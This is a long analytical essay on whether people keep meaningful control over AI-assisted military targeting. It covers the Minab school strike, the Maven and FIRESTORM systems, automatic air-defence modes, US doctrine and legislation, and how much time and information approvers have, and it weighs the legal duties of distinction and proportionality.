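No published official finding links AI to the strike. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March, but had yet to release the results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Bloomberg later reported the unpublished findings, citing anonymous officials. They listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with outdated intelligence, a hurried schedule and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty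 intel, dated imagery*, which covers the mission's report, mentions no finding about AI.

If the officials' account is right, the mistake began with people. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the targeting database still listed the site as a military compound. Walls had separated the school from the compound by about 2017. An analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the database. Nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the attack.

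Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. According to The Free Press Journal, Palantir, which makes Maven, denies responsibility for the data or for spotting flaws in it, and says there is no evidence that its software was to blame. Both accounts could be true if the staff relied on a check that the product did not include. In that case, an approver would have seen no warning and taken its absence as a good sign. Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

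The strike partly supports the critics, because a wrong label entered the process early and later approvals did not correct it. But the label came from a database that people maintained, and no published evidence shows that an AI system nominated the school. The strike was also a cruise missile attack on a fixed site in planners' records. An Army unit chasing a rocket launcher risks different mistakes, although it may also use Maven.

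### The September hearing and Congress

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives that cannot write legislation, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Its official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed decision-support systems among the subjects and warned of "the erosion of meaningful human control". In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that witnesses thought human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

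The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or the Army. The hearing is good evidence that the critics' argument has reached Congress, but the people who run the systems did not respond to it there.

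Some lawmakers had already asked for more than an approval step. In July, two Democrats and a Republican introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) quotes its requirement that lethal uses of autonomous or AI-enabled weapons have "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". A supervisor who could only stop the weapon might satisfy that clause because of the "or". The bill would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a source that does not rely on AI.

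The second requirement addresses the critics' objection more directly. A gunner looking through his sights would probably meet it, but the drone at Yuma that confirmed a launcher with its own recognition software would not. The source used for the check has to be up to date as well as independent, because the rule alone might not have protected the school in Minab. A planner who checked the old database would have found a non-AI source confirming that the site was military.

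ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for urgent defence. Five seconds would stop the fastest reflexive clicks but would not give anyone new information about the target. ARI also wants developers to document training data and known failures before the government buys a system, because it believes the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once units have the equipment. This documentation requirement is close to Horowitz and Scharre's third condition.

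Other lawmakers wanted controls on the planning software itself. Clark, an analyst who directs a centre at the Hudson Institute, said the proposal meant there must be "some kind of governance" around the decision-support systems used in Iran (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

### Older targeting also relied on filters

Commanders have always made decisions using information that other people selected. An observer, for example, may report two vehicles and leave out a third. If filtering by others removes control, commanders did not have control before FIRESTORM either.

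Human reviewers also miss errors. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had the wrong location for a Yugoslav military office. Several reviews missed the mistake, and the databases that should have exposed it did not show the embassy's current address. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a smaller case from Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an enemy target, so he authorised fire that wounded two American Rangers. He thinks software that compared the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he opposes letting a machine make the decision.

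Software can also filter better than people. In the XVIII Airborne Corps' 2021 test, people did better when the software showed them where to look, and ARI itself calls Maven a clear example of automation that reduces analysts' errors.

Critics can answer that human filters differ from AI ones in ways that matter for control. A commander can ask an observer what he saw and how sure he is, and the observer is accountable for a careless report. Observers also make different mistakes, while units that use the same faulty model may all make the same one. But engineers who find a fault in a shared model can correct it for every unit, and they can test the model on thousands of images before a battle.

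The reply refutes the claim that an approver must personally see everything. It is weaker against the narrower claim that someone accountable must have looked at the object, because the older system usually included such a person and the satellite-to-cannon chain may not have.

### Why the US government prefers "judgment"

The United States explained its wording in a 2018 paper on human-machine interaction, submitted to the UN expert group. It argued that no fixed level of human involvement suits every weapon, so "appropriate" has to vary with the type of weapon, the setting and the function. It also argued that the aim is for a weapon to do what the commander intended, and that people may take "control" to mean manual control, which can make a weapon less accurate. A guided missile that corrects its own course may carry out the commander's intention better than a shell that nobody can steer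 after firing.

The same paper says that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises little or no judgment, however much control he has over the weapon. This is the critics' main point, and it means that an approval step is not enough by the US government's own reasoning. Under both the American standard and Article 36's, the unanswered question about Yuma is whether the operators looked at anything besides the recommendation.

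The Pentagon's flexible standard has no published minimum level of judgment for a sensor-to-shooter chain, so outsiders cannot tell when a chain falls short. The term "meaningful human control" is no more precise by itself, but its advocates have proposed conditions that a chain can fail. FIRESTORM failed the condition on testing in 2020.

The American standard may also have weakened. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued in March that a January memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. It is unclear whether the memo did so, because Bloomberg still described the requirement as current policy in June.

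## The position that some targets can be engaged without individual approval

Gen. Murray, who defended human approval at Yuma, argued in 2021 that some targets might not need it. His example was a swarm of a hundred or more drones, flying low and jamming American sensors so that the defenders would see them only at the last moment. Breaking Defense reported that he asked whether a person could choose which to engage first and then make 100 separate decisions. He also asked whether anyone needed to be in the loop when the target was an uncrewed machine. He said a person had to take part in the decision if the target was a human being.

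### A hundred drones

Arithmetic supports Murray's doubt about human ability. A small drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres in three minutes. One operator approving 100 shots in that time would have 1.8 seconds for each. Ten operators would have 18 seconds per shot, but they would need a way to avoid choosing the same drones. The Defense Post's *US General Suggests Human Control Over AI Not Always Possible*, though, quotes Murray from an earlier webinar as calling the task "not impossible, but harder".

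The arithmetic is a reason not to approve each drone separately, but an operator could still see the swarm on a screen and give one approval for attacking all of it, leaving the software to allocate the shots. The Pentagon's idea of a "specific target group" would allow this. A single approval would keep a person in the loop, but it would work badly if the drones arrived from several directions over an hour or if friendly drones were flying among them.

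Murray's questions about machine control varied in scope. In an interview for Osborn's *A Debate's Brewing Over Allowing AI To Destroy Drone Swarms*, he asked whether a machine could make "the initial decision" about which weapons to use against a swarm and in what order. A soldier could still give the command to open fire after the machine had settled pairing and priority. Choosing the sequence is a large part of the problem because the swarm he described to the conference was mixed. Asia Times quotes him as saying that some drones would be lethal, while others would be sensing, jamming or commanding. He raised a broader possibility when he asked whether a human was needed in the loop at all.

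Officials also disagreed about what policy already allowed. Murray said the military was "in many ways" firing automatically at such targets already. Col. Marc Pelini, of the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said in early 2021 that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop", according to ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021). This is stricter than the 2012 directive, which permitted supervised autonomous weapons for defending bases. Pelini may have been describing the rules of engagement for counter-drone units, or counting a supervisor who could stop the weapon as part of the decision. But he expected defences against hundreds or thousands of drones to need speed, and told reporters that a system might "operate within a set of parameters".

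### Automatic modes on C-RAM and Patriot

Murray's precedents were two air defence systems, the Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system (C-RAM) and Patriot. C-RAM is a rapid-firing gun that the Army adapted from the Navy's Phalanx anti-missile gun to protect its bases. Patriot fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles over much longer distances.

In automatic mode, a radar tracks an object and a computer compares the track with criteria people have set. For a mortar shell, those criteria might include its speed, arc and likely landing point. If the track matches, the weapon fires unless a person stops it. The crew decides when to switch the mode on and then supervises. Breaking Defense describes automatic fire as an available mode on Patriot, so the crew can choose whether to use it.

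C-RAM is a good precedent for firing at a machine without individual approval. A mortar shell has nobody inside it, and there may be only seconds left to stop it once the radar has tracked it. Its path is also evidence of an attack. If the radar has tracked the shell correctly and it will land on the base, the crew does not need to know who fired it or which model it is.

Patriot fits Murray's argument less well because it also defends against crewed aircraft. In 2003, batteries in automatic mode mistakenly killed three American and British pilots. The automatic mode shows that the Army had accepted firing without individual approval, but not that it had limited this to targets with nobody aboard.

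### Approving a class, an area and a time window

People still make some decisions when a weapon can engage targets without individual approval. In The Cipher Brief's *Former top NATO commander warns of drone swarm threat*, an interviewer asked Gen. Philip Breedlove about drones that choose their own targets after launch. He replied that a person still chooses the area and the target, teaches the machine to recognise it and sets the rules of engagement. On this view, the commander approves a class of targets before anyone has seen a particular one.

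Suppose a base commander expects a drone attack overnight. At 01:00 she allows the base's guns to fire automatically until 04:00 at small uncrewed aircraft flying towards the base, below 300 metres and within three kilometres of it. Airspace staff have closed that area to friendly aircraft. She forbids the guns to fire east because there is a village in that direction. A sergeant watches the screen and can stop the guns.

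| Judgment | What the commander decides at 01:00 | What the software then settles for each object |
|---|---|---|
| What the object is | The permitted class is small uncrewed aircraft | Whether this radar track belongs to one |
| Whether the attack is lawful | The guns may not fire towards the village | Whether this shot stays within the permitted directions |
| Whether it is worth attacking now | Any drone that meets the conditions is worth a shot | Which drone to engage first |
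| Which weapon to use | Which guns may take part | Which gun fires |

The commander no longer decides whether to fire at any particular drone. If one of her own drones comes back early at 02:10 with a broken radio, it may meet every condition she set for firing. She would not fire on it, but the guns will unless the sergeant recognises it in time. The guns also won't hold fire if a family leaves the village and walks under the permitted line of fire, because she set no rule about people on the ground.

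How broad the permission is therefore matters a great deal. If the commander waits until the drones are on their way and opens a ten-minute window, she knows most of what she would know if she approved each shot. If she leaves the permission in place for a month, she is relying on facts that may have changed. A land mine is close to the extreme case. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, pointed out in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that a mine cannot tell friend from foe and is difficult to recall. Its area is fixed, its target class is anything that sets it off, and its window may have no end.

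Army commanders already approved classes of target through the attack guidance matrix, but an observer or radar crew reported a particular object before a unit fired. Under the base commander's order, the radar and its software report the object, and the guns fire on it.

Approving the class of targets in advance could also help with a legal problem that Murray raised but did not solve. A military lawyer had always stood beside him at the map when he made life-and-death decisions. In a faster war, he said, commanders would rarely have time for that discussion. A lawyer could review the base commander's order in the afternoon, question the three-hour window and ask about the village. The lawyer would have more time than during the attack, but could advise only on circumstances that someone had foreseen.

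The arrangement also leaves someone answerable, since the base commander is responsible for her order. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, notes that states agreed in Geneva in 2019 that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of weapons must be retained. It is harder to say how far the commander is to blame for a shot that met her conditions but that she would have refused if she had seen the target.

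### The 2026 doctrine and the presidential memorandum

The Pentagon's April 2026 revision of its joint targeting publication moved towards this position. A new chapter on the future of targeting includes a passage on AI starting actions while people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV.

"Action" could mean anything from software sending a drone to photograph a vehicle to software firing at one. Having a person monitor the software without approving its actions first is far less worrying when it is only taking photographs. Bloomberg quotes no definition that shows which the Joint Staff meant, although the chapter also raises the possibility of completely autonomous systems.

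In the same publication, the Joint Staff also wrote that relying exclusively on AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it called for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but did not supply them. It warned against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it kept commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, whatever automated tools they use. A commander can hold that responsibility while approving classes of target, so these cautions do not settle whether someone must approve each target.

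The revision's chapter about the future does not authorise a weapon to fire, but the rest of the revision is already reaching the services. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) describes a new edition of the service's targeting doctrine that adopts updates from the joint publication, including 50 revised definitions.

A Pentagon official assured Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions." That is consistent with this chapter, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about what may follow. But it is hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of C-RAM and Patriot, unless the official did not consider shooting down a shell a critical decision. If so, the assurance would not rule out the arrangement Murray described.

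President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 does not require anyone to approve individual targets. It orders an update of Directive 3000.09 to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The White House also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended use. People can shape a steerable system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives.

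These standards apply to the whole system rather than to each shot. The base commander's guns could meet all of them if engineers had tested the guns well and the sergeant could switch them off. This fits Murray's position, because the approval of a class of targets is only as reliable as the software that decides what belongs to it. Approving a class also makes testing more important, since no approver will be there to reject a false detection. The memorandum orders officials to develop standard methods for testing national security AI.

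AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Adm. Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, could foresee AI determining which targets to hit. He said people must be confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

The Pentagon had still not published the updated directive by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report. The Post's sources also said that American and Russian diplomats removed several provisions from the draft Geneva text on 4 September, the last day of the experts' session, including one that would have required a person to check targets chosen by AI before a strike. If the sources are right, the US government would not accept, even in a non-binding text, a check that the Army says it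 performed at Yuma.

That is weaker evidence about American practice than it may appear, because the diplomats may have been objecting to international rules and not to the safeguards themselves. They reportedly also removed a requirement that systems be reliable, even though Trump had ordered the same for American systems three months earlier.

Moving people from approving targets to monitoring systems also creates work, because developers have to design systems that people can monitor. The Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI encourage real-time monitoring, but the division that helps to teach them had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, KJZZ reports. The vacancies suggest that developers will get limited help with this design work. They reveal little about whether a gun crew would be watching its screen, because the division does not supervise weapons in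 battle.

### Crewed vehicles and air defences

Murray's exception would not have covered the main targets at Yuma. The mock anti-aircraft launchers, rocket launcher and tanks represented equipment that usually has a crew, so destroying it would usually kill people. Murray's rule required a person to take part in those decisions. His argument about swarms is therefore consistent with his defence of the approval step at Yuma, and it does not support removing that step from an artillery strike on a crewed launcher.

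The Pentagon's wording is less clear than Murray's. Its exemption for supervised defensive weapons covers "materiel targets", which SOFREP's *DoD on killer AI robots* presents as machines, not people. That leaves unclear whether crewed machines, such as tanks, count as materiel. If they do, the exemption covers more targets than Murray's line allows. If not, it doesn't cover Patriot's automatic mode when the target is a crewed aircraft.

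The line is also difficult to turn into an instruction that software can follow. A camera may not show whether anyone is in a launcher's cab. The problem will grow as armies field driverless versions of existing vehicles. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the planned command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. US adversaries are building uncrewed forces too. More targets will then have nobody aboard, but the software will have to tell them from crewed vehicles that look the same. A commander could set the software to treat every doubtful vehicle as crewed, but most targets on the ground would then need individual approval again.

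Supporters of a looser rule can point out that the law of war does not make Murray's distinction between people and machines. It allows forces to attack both enemy soldiers and enemy machines, and requires them to protect civilians in either case. His distinction has more to do with the consequences of a mistake, since a gun that fires at a bird wastes ammunition, but a missile that hits a bus instead of a launcher kills the passengers.

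But an attack on a machine can also kill people. Warrior Maven's *Autonomous weapons may fire without humans but only on defense* reports that Murray used the phrase "non-lethal decisions" when he discussed how much human involvement a swarm defence needed. Shells fired at a swarm still fall to the ground, and a drone shot down over a market may land on the people below. In that respect, automatic fire at an empty launcher in a desert could be safer than automatic fire at a drone over a town. A rule based on who might be hurt would fit the moral concern better than one based on who is aboard, but it would be harder to apply because the software would need information about everyone nearby.

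Murray's argument from numbers also applies to human targets. Mind Matters (2021) quotes a Wired account of a drill in which robots searched for terrorists thought to be hiding among several buildings. There were too many robots for an operator to watch closely, so they had instructions to find and eliminate enemy combatants when necessary. The large numbers were on the attacking side, and the targets were people. If being too busy to supervise were enough to justify removing approval, it would justify removing it in that drill. Murray avoids that conclusion only because he separately holds that people should make decisions about human life.

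### From defence to attack

C-RAM has three advantages that an attacking unit usually lacks. It has to fire before the incoming shell lands, while an attacker can often wait or send a drone for another look. The shell's path is evidence of hostility, but a parked vehicle has to be identified by its appearance or signals. A base commander can also keep friendly aircraft out of a small, familiar area, whereas there may be civilians near an enemy launcher whom she doesn't know about.

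These differences remain even when there are many targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to help strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, Task & Purpose reports. Officials say people made the decisions to strike. Planners could divide the list among themselves and postpone a doubtful strike, which a crew facing a swarm cannot do.

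The main argument for automatic attack is that communications can fail. CSIS argues that a drone dependent on a human operator becomes useless when jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link. A weapon that has to wait for approval would therefore fail when the enemy was resisting effectively. CSIS also reports that a single small attack drone in Ukraine needs three to six people, and it expects software eventually to make the decisions from detection to strike, in attack as well as defence. It warns that Russia is learning from autonomous systems while the United States deliberates, but concludes that nobody has yet fielded a weapon that can carry out that whole sequence by itself.

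When a drone loses its communications link, the commander's earlier decisions matter more because nobody can correct them after launch. If a bus pulled up beside the target of a drone that had lost contact 50 kilometres away, nobody could call off the attack. C-RAM is a poor precedent for such a weapon because a crew supervises it, and the base commander's sergeant could stop its guns.

A closer precedent for attack is the Israeli Harpy, in service for decades, which circles over an area and dives on radars that it detects. Air defence radars are unusually easy to recognise because they transmit signals. That makes air defences better candidates for approval by class than trucks or tanks, but the signal does not show who is standing beside the radar, and a strike could hit the people operating it.

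American policy does not forbid an offensive weapon of this kind. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Such a weapon would normally need senior review, and approval for defensive use would not automatically cover it. Coffman, now retired, told Task & Purpose in 2026 that American adversaries were developing weapons that fire when a sensor detects movement, which he presented as something the US military was not doing.

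Defence and attack overlap most when the Army fires back at artillery. If a radar has just traced a salvo of rockets to a launcher, the evidence of hostility is similar to the evidence C-RAM relies on, and the launcher may drive away within minutes. A commander could reasonably approve return fire in advance for a small area she knows is empty of civilians. The opening shot at Yuma differed because the software had found the launcher in a satellite photograph, and no account mentions it having fired. In both cases a real launcher would probably have had a crew, so Murray's rule would still have required a person to take part in the decision.

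## Did approvers have enough time and information to judge?

How much an approver really decides depends on how long he has and what he can see. The Army's best-known figure for the whole process is 20 seconds, but Army officials and the reporters at Yuma gave several others. These figures do not all measure the same thing.

### What the published times cover

In C4ISRNET's definition, which is the clearest, the 20 seconds end when a weapon receives the order to engage. Approval comes before that order, and the satellite link, the software and the network also used some of the time, so the operators had less than 20 seconds to decide.

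| Source | Before | After | What the clock seems to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ISRNET | 20 minutes | 20 seconds | Collecting sensor data to ordering a weapon to engage |
| Aviation Week | About 20 minutes | 20 seconds | "Decision cycle time", with no stated start or end |
| Murray and Hagner | 10 to 20 minutes | Under 30 seconds | A call for fire, from sensor to shooter |
| AFCEA | Almost 20 minutes | 32 seconds | Relaying data in one passage, making decisions in another |
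| Stars and Stripes | "Tens of minutes" | Under a minute | Satellite detection to the cannon firing, including a commander's decision |
| Richardson, at CSIS | About 14 minutes | "Seconds", after the 2021 experiment | Seeing a target to rounds landing on it |

AFCEA's wording matters most for working out how long the approver had, because it affects whether the 32 seconds included the decision. The approver had at most 32 seconds if it did, but could have taken any length of time if the figure covered only relaying data.

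Richardson's figures are hard to compare with the others because they include the shell's flight time. His 14-minute figure is an average from the National Training Center, where soldiers watch a mock enemy come down a valley. A shell takes more than a minute to fly 40 kilometres, so the long cannon shots could not have gone from sighting to impact in under a minute. He may have been thinking of weapons closer to the target, or have left the flight time out of the later figure.

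The flight time also gives a rough check on the opening shot at Yuma, since C4ISRNET reports that identifying the target and sending the orders took less time than the shell took to arrive. That is consistent with 20 seconds, but also with a full minute. The U.S. Army's *Project Convergence a generational shift for Army* measures the interval from when a target is identified to its prosecution, which would exclude the satellite's work and give people a larger share of the time.

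The 20-second figure was also a best case. Developers told Fox News that the process took as little as 20 seconds "in some cases". C4ISRNET notes that the time depended on the quality of the network and the number of hops between sensor and destination. Roque (2020), in Janes, called 20 seconds a goal the Army had "seemingly achieved". Nobody published an average or said how many engagements the Army had timed, so approvers may have had much longer in other engagements.

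### A budget for 20 seconds

No published account breaks the 20 seconds down into machine time and human time. The estimate below uses assumed figures to show how much time an approver would have at different machine speeds. It includes time for the operator in Washington State who forwarded the target message, and it allows three seconds at Yuma for reading FIRESTORM's pop-up and clicking.

| Step (seconds, all assumed) | Fast machines | Middling machines | Slow machines |
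|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading and analysing the image | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Sending the target message to Yuma | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Choosing a weapon and displaying the result | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sending the order to the gun | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forwarding the message by hand | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reading the pop-up and clicking | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Left for examining the target | 9 | 4 | None (one second over) |

With slow machines, the steps take more than 20 seconds even if nobody examines the target. In that case, the Army must have started its clock later, or the operators must have clicked faster than assumed in the budget. A total of 32 seconds would leave 21, 16 or 11 seconds to examine the target, depending on machine speed. Stars and Stripes' one-minute limit would leave at most about 40 to 50 seconds, minus the time the gun crew needed to fire.

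Four seconds is sometimes enough. A person can grasp the gist of an ordinary photograph in under a second, so an operator with the image already open might notice that the software had marked an empty field. Telling a launcher from a fuel lorry in a satellite photograph is harder, and four seconds leaves no time to find the image, zoom in or ask a colleague.

The Army's headline figure of 20 seconds is also too short for operators to send a drone to confirm a detection, unless one is already near the target. A small drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers only about 560 metres in that time. The fastest shots at Yuma were therefore probably not the best-checked ones.

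The budget assumes the operator first sees the target when the pop-up appears. A real operator may have been watching the same ground for an hour. At Yuma he may even have known which targets to expect, since the plan Lacdan described for the visitor days had only two. Such an operator could decide well in a few seconds because he had already done most of his thinking.

### 1,000 decisions an hour

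The XVIII Airborne Corps hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds for the whole targeting cell. If its roughly 20 members all decided on separate targets, each would have about 72 seconds per decision. But Probasco describes a process in which analysts review detections and other people choose targets. If 15 of the 20 were analysts and five were approvers, an analyst would have 54 seconds for each detection and an approver would have 18 seconds.

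An average of 18 seconds per target could be reasonable if, for example, an approver dismissed nine obvious mistakes in five seconds each and spent 135 seconds on the tenth case. But an approver who spent 18 seconds on every target, however doubtful it was, would also meet the published goal.

Targets also do not arrive at even intervals. Suppose they reach one approver at random, 18 seconds apart on average, and his decision times vary widely. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before he starts on a target:

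average wait = average decision time × (share of time busy ÷ share of time free)

If the approver averages nine seconds a decision, he is busy half the time and a target waits about nine seconds. If he averages 16 seconds, he is busy almost 90 per cent of the time and a target waits more than two minutes. At 18 seconds he has no slack, and the queue tends to keep growing. Spending seven more seconds on each target adds about two minutes to the wait, during which a launcher may drive away. An approver who can see the queue has a strong reason to hurry, even though nobody has set him a time limit.

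Another planning figure is less extreme. In February 2026, Col. Jeff Pickler, who commands the Army's 2nd Multi-Domain Task Force, said that processing 1,500 targets a day in Europe would be "beyond the human scope", according to Dagens' *US Army says it is “drowning in data”, forcing shift to AI*. That is one target every 58 seconds around the clock. Ten people on duty at a time could give each target almost ten minutes, but Pickler was talking about all the work of processing a target, not just the approval.

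Processing more targets leaves less time for each one unless the staff grows too. GZERO Media (2026) reports that adding large language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. With the same ten people, the time per target would fall from about 14 minutes to just under three.

### What the approver could see

More time helps only if the approver has something to examine. The items on a screen support different judgments.

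| Item | What it helps an approver judge | What it leaves open | Available at Yuma in 2020? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map symbol | Whether friendly units are near, and the distance from each weapon | Whether the software identified the object correctly | Yes |
| Still image | What the object is, and what was near it at the time | Anything that has changed since | Yes, on request |
| Live video | What the object is doing, who is in view, whether it is already wrecked | Anyone indoors or outside the picture | Yes, on request |
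| Confidence score | How far to trust the identification | Lawfulness, military value and choice of weapon | Not reported |
| Reasons for the pairing | Whether the weapon suits the target | Whether the object is a target at all | Not reported |

A confidence score is useful only if it is well calibrated. For example, about nine in ten detections scored at 90 per cent should be correct. Stars and Stripes wrote that FIRESTORM decided "with confidence" whether an object was a target, but did not report that operators saw a numerical score. Even a well-calibrated score does not show whether civilians live near the target.

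The reasons for the pairing matter to the legal judgment as well as the tactical one. If FIRESTORM had shown the area its recommended shell would damage, an operator could have compared that area with the buildings in the image. The factors C4ISRNET lists, such as terrain and proximity, do not clearly include the damage area.

Maven users in 2026 have more to look at. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes potential targets appearing inside a yellow box on satellite or drone video. The user selects one and compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. These comparisons help him choose a weapon, but he has to study the picture inside the box to decide whether the label is right. CSIS reports that the screen can also show information about civilian populations, which would help users judge civilian harm better than anything reporters described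 at Yuma.

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. It gives good evidence for the speed but does not measure the quality of the decisions. GZERO Media reports the journalist Katrina Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". He could see little information about why the software had flagged each target. The account concerns one soldier, so it does not show how common the habit is.

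Software for a senior artillery officer may also direct attention away from the target's identification. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives examples of what such systems could show different users. A corps-level fires officer could see likely threats, the priority for engaging them and the units best able to do so. This information would help the officer judge a target's value and choose a weapon, but the officer would have to rely on someone else for the identification.

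Some recommendations combine information from many sources. Pickler's task force tested software that links shipping activity, power outages, supply deliveries and other signs to flag possible military preparations. Pickler said the software replaces weeks of connecting information scattered across thousands of reports. If such a flag led to a strike, an approver would need to see the main reports and know how the software had connected them to check it, since a glance at a video would not be enough. That might take far longer than the software took to produce the flag.

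### What the law asks of the approver

Distinction, the rule that forces may attack only military targets, depends on identifying the target correctly. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An enemy rocket launcher almost always qualifies. A lorry may qualify if it carries ammunition but not if it carries flour, and the two cases can look identical from above.

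Proportionality, the rule against excessive harm to civilians, requires weighing that harm against the military advantage expected from the strike. The approver, or someone whose work he relies on, needs some idea of who is near the target, what the chosen weapon will do and what destroying the target is worth at that moment. No formula converts expected deaths into military advantage, so someone has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

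The duty to take feasible precautions requires attackers to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful. Suppose FIRESTORM recommends a cannon against a launcher parked 60 metres from a farmhouse. The approver might need information that a map symbol and the name of a gun don't provide, such as whether anyone is inside the farmhouse, whether a more precise weapon is available, and whether the launcher is likely to move away from the house.

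The law sets no minimum time for checking a target. How much checking is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the danger to the attacker's own troops. A commander can reasonably check less when a launcher is about to fire than when it is parked with its crew asleep. Lack of time is a weaker defence when the attacker's own procedure caused the haste, for example when a commander was given 20 seconds to decide but could safely have waited five minutes.

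Speed also leaves little time to consult the lawyer Murray was used to having beside him at the map. He warned that in a future war "you're not going to have 30 seconds to stand around a mapboard", Breaking Defense reported. According to his article with Hagner, FIRESTORM needed less than 30 seconds for the whole process. If a commander used the software at that speed, a lawyer could object only by interrupting.

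The change would be smaller for routine artillery missions. Murray was recalling decisions at brigade and division headquarters in a counter-insurgency, where civilians were often close to the fighting. An artillery battery in a large war would not normally consult a lawyer before firing on each tank. Speed would do the most harm in the doubtful cases that officers used to bring to the map. Breaking Defense reported that the speakers who followed Murray did not seem to have a solution.

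### What the range left out

The targets at Yuma were all mock-ups on the Army's own range, so operators barely exercised the legal judgments of distinction and proportionality. An operator who approved every recommendation without looking would have made no mistake in either.

The Army recorded the 20-second time in a training area, where nobody had to judge whether a strike might harm civilians. The result is evidence of how quickly the chain could run when every target was lawful to strike, but not that people can make a difficult legal judgment in the same time. The figure of about 14 minutes has the same weakness because it also comes from a training area.

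A more recent exercise suggests a slower pace. At African Lion, held in Morocco in May 2026 and also on a mock battlefield, a person approved a target and ordered an artillery unit to strike after a three-minute process, according to CBS News (2026). Lt. Col. Ramon Leonguerrero said it might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. Three minutes is nine times as long as 20 seconds and would leave time to study an image, but CBS News does not report how much of it the approver used.

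### Judging in advance, and using the time saved

The Army can reasonably reply to these calculations that the approver builds on earlier decisions. Commanders have already ranked the targets, marked no-fire areas and, with their lawyers, set rules of engagement, which state when troops may use force and against whom. Staff can estimate which weapons would endanger a village and prohibit them near it. If this work was done well, the approver only has to check that the object fits the rules and that nothing important has changed. Checking a launcher in empty desert that scouts searched an hour ago might take no more than a few seconds.

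However well approvers prepare, they still need a recent image, and time to look at it, to know what is at the target now. Preparation therefore makes the shortest decision times defensible in clear cases, but it helps little when a vehicle turns up somewhere unexpected. Nobody has reported what rules of engagement or restricted areas, if any, the operators at Yuma were applying.

The other part of the reply is that software frees time for judgment by taking over clerical work. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven from day to day, said that before such tools people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and about 3 per cent analysing it. On his rough figures, an analyst with an hour would spend less than two minutes on analysis. If software cut the gathering to one minute, the analyst could spend 18 minutes on analysis, ten times as long,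 and still finish in 19 minutes.

But some of the time saved had not been spent on clerical work. *The U.S. Army's Project Convergence 2020 Is the Future of War*, in The National Interest, reports that target coordinates no longer had to go through lengthy procedures at higher headquarters before reaching a weapon. Some of those procedures would have only added delay, but others may have given another officer a chance to object. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the Maven developers' decision cycle originally had people at six points. According to her reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing them at three of those points, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. A person still made the final decision to strike.

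In the fastest engagements at Yuma, the process shrank from as much as 20 minutes to 20 seconds, so only a few seconds of the time saved could have gone to the approver's review. In slower engagements, he may have gained much more time. Manson said that to show whether it vets decisions properly, the military would have to disclose how long it takes over each one and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target.

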